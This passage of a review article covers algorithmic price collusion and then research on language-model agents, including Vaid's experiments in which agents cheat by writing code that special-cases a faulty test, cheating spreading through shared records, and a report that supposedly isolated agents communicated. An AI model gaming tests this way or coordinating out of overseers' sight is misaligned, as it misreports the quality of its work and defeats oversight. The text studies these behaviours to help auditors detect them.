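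The exact percentages are less certain. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average margin increase of 9%. The contrast between stations with and without competitors appeared in both versions. The instrument would fail if brands that promoted the software changed their stations' pricing in some other way at the same time.

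Even if the effect is real, it may not come from separate programs learning to cooperate. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems. The program's design might lead neighbouring stations that use it to set similar prices. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that their data don't show which station used which program, and recommend that authorities carry out a census.

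The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy centre that has filed court briefs against broad theories of algorithmic collusion, argues that algorithms amplify existing market conditions rather than create new ones, so coordination remains a problem only in markets already prone to it. The German results partly fit this view, since the large increases occurred in markets with only two or three stations. But Assad and colleagues compared these markets with others of the same kind, so the software appears to have made a substantial difference even there.

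Other recent studies suggest that high prices are not inevitable. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. When they handed over pricing completely, prices were higher in the first game but fell in later games as participants overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. The experiment provided only limited evidence that such algorithms encourage collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents evidence that prices may even be lower when algorithms also bid for advertising. An auditor who looked only at how sellers set their prices would miss that they also influence each other through their advertising bids.

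### Cheating among language-model agents

Language-model agents are easier to experiment on than petrol stations, because a researcher can start many copies of the same model and decide what each one sees. Vaid (2026) used this approach to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, and fixed the plan for each experiment before running it.

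Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. Each agent also had instructions not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer.

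Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

However, Vaid did not assign the agents to these two groups. Whether an agent saw a cheat depended on what its teammates had done. Teammates worked on the same problem, so a problem that invited cheating could have led several of them to cheat independently. Other experiments avoided this difficulty by planting a record and changing one feature of it:

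| Comparison | Share that cheated | What determined the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat in the team's record, or only honest work | 94% and 4% | Teammates' behaviour |
| One accepted cheat in a planted record, or none | 96% and 44% | The experimenter |
| Cheat accepted, or acceptance later reversed by an audit | 96% and 68% | The experimenter |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network, or none | 44% and 2% | Neighbours' behaviour |
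| Honest agents in a network silent, or posting warnings | 30% and 12% | The experimenter |

Agents in the planted-record experiments were copies of the same model, so the experimenter's choice of what they saw worked much like random assignment. Planting one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating by 52 percentage points, compared with a difference of 90 points in the live teams (94% versus 4%). The two experiments differed in other ways, but the gap between these results is a reason not to treat the live-team difference as the size of the effect.

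The 44% cheating rate when the record contained no cheats was probably due to the instructions. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when they were not told this. Part of the difference between lone agents and teams therefore came from the wording of the task rather than the teammates.

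A teammate's cheat could spread because seeing it accepted made cheating look permissible, or because it showed other agents how to cheat. The planted records support both explanations. Changing only the label affected how many agents copied the cheat, which suggests that apparent permission mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. An auditor who only checks that a system rejects bad work could miss the effect of leaving that work where other agents can read it.

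Vaid's network experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Live agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than those without one. However, seeing honest neighbours fail the test also made agents more likely to cheat, so some of this difference could come from neighbourhoods where many honest agents failed. Vaid did choose which networks had agents that posted warnings, but a comparison of only 12 networks has few independent units.

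The influence also depended on the task and the model. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In separate tests with a single team record, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Past exposure could carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An auditor who gives the same agent several tests in a row may therefore be measuring the effect of an earlier test.

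All the agents had fixed parameters, so they influenced one another through what they read, not through training on rewards. Vaid measured effects on behaviour, and the petrol study measured effects on profits. Testing each agent alone would have missed both kinds of influence.

### Testing a group for coordination

Vaid knew which routes connected the agents because the experiments supplied them. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, so an auditor should not assume a list of possible routes is complete. If the routes are unknown, the auditor can look for signs of coordination in the agents' behaviour.

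Riedl developed such tests for the guessing game in which ten language-model agents try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. One test asks whether the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' individual guesses do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

I is mutual information, V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and the sum runs over all agents. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high only if exactly one of them guessed high. Neither guess alone helps predict the next error, but the present total predicts it completely, so S is 1 bit. A positive score indicates that the agents' guesses matter in combination.

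Agents can coordinate and still have a low score. If both agents always make the same guess, and that guess determines the next error, each guess alone provides 1 bit of information about the error, and the two together also provide only 1 bit. S is then 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl therefore also measured how well groups of three agents jointly predicted the next error.

Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One swaps the agents' guesses within each round, which removes lasting differences between agents. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's habits but breaks the alignment between its guesses and those of the other agents. An auditor can use both comparisons to distinguish agents that have taken on different roles from agents that merely change at the same time.

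Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. In the test that used three agents' guesses, coordination appeared only with the prompt that combined personas with an instruction to think about the other agents. Because Riedl set the prompts, the difference is evidence that the prompts changed how the agents coordinated. But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly, so more coordination did not clearly mean better results.

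The only link between these agents was shared feedback on their total, so evidence of coordination doesn't prove that agents are exchanging messages. An auditor could change or withhold such feedback for some groups to see whether the coordination disappears.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends analyses like Riedl's for checking claims that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. These analyses are less suitable for judging a single group. In the test of the group's error, only about 3.5% of Riedl's 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than chance would produce. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups, but an auditor of a system already in use may have only one group to study.
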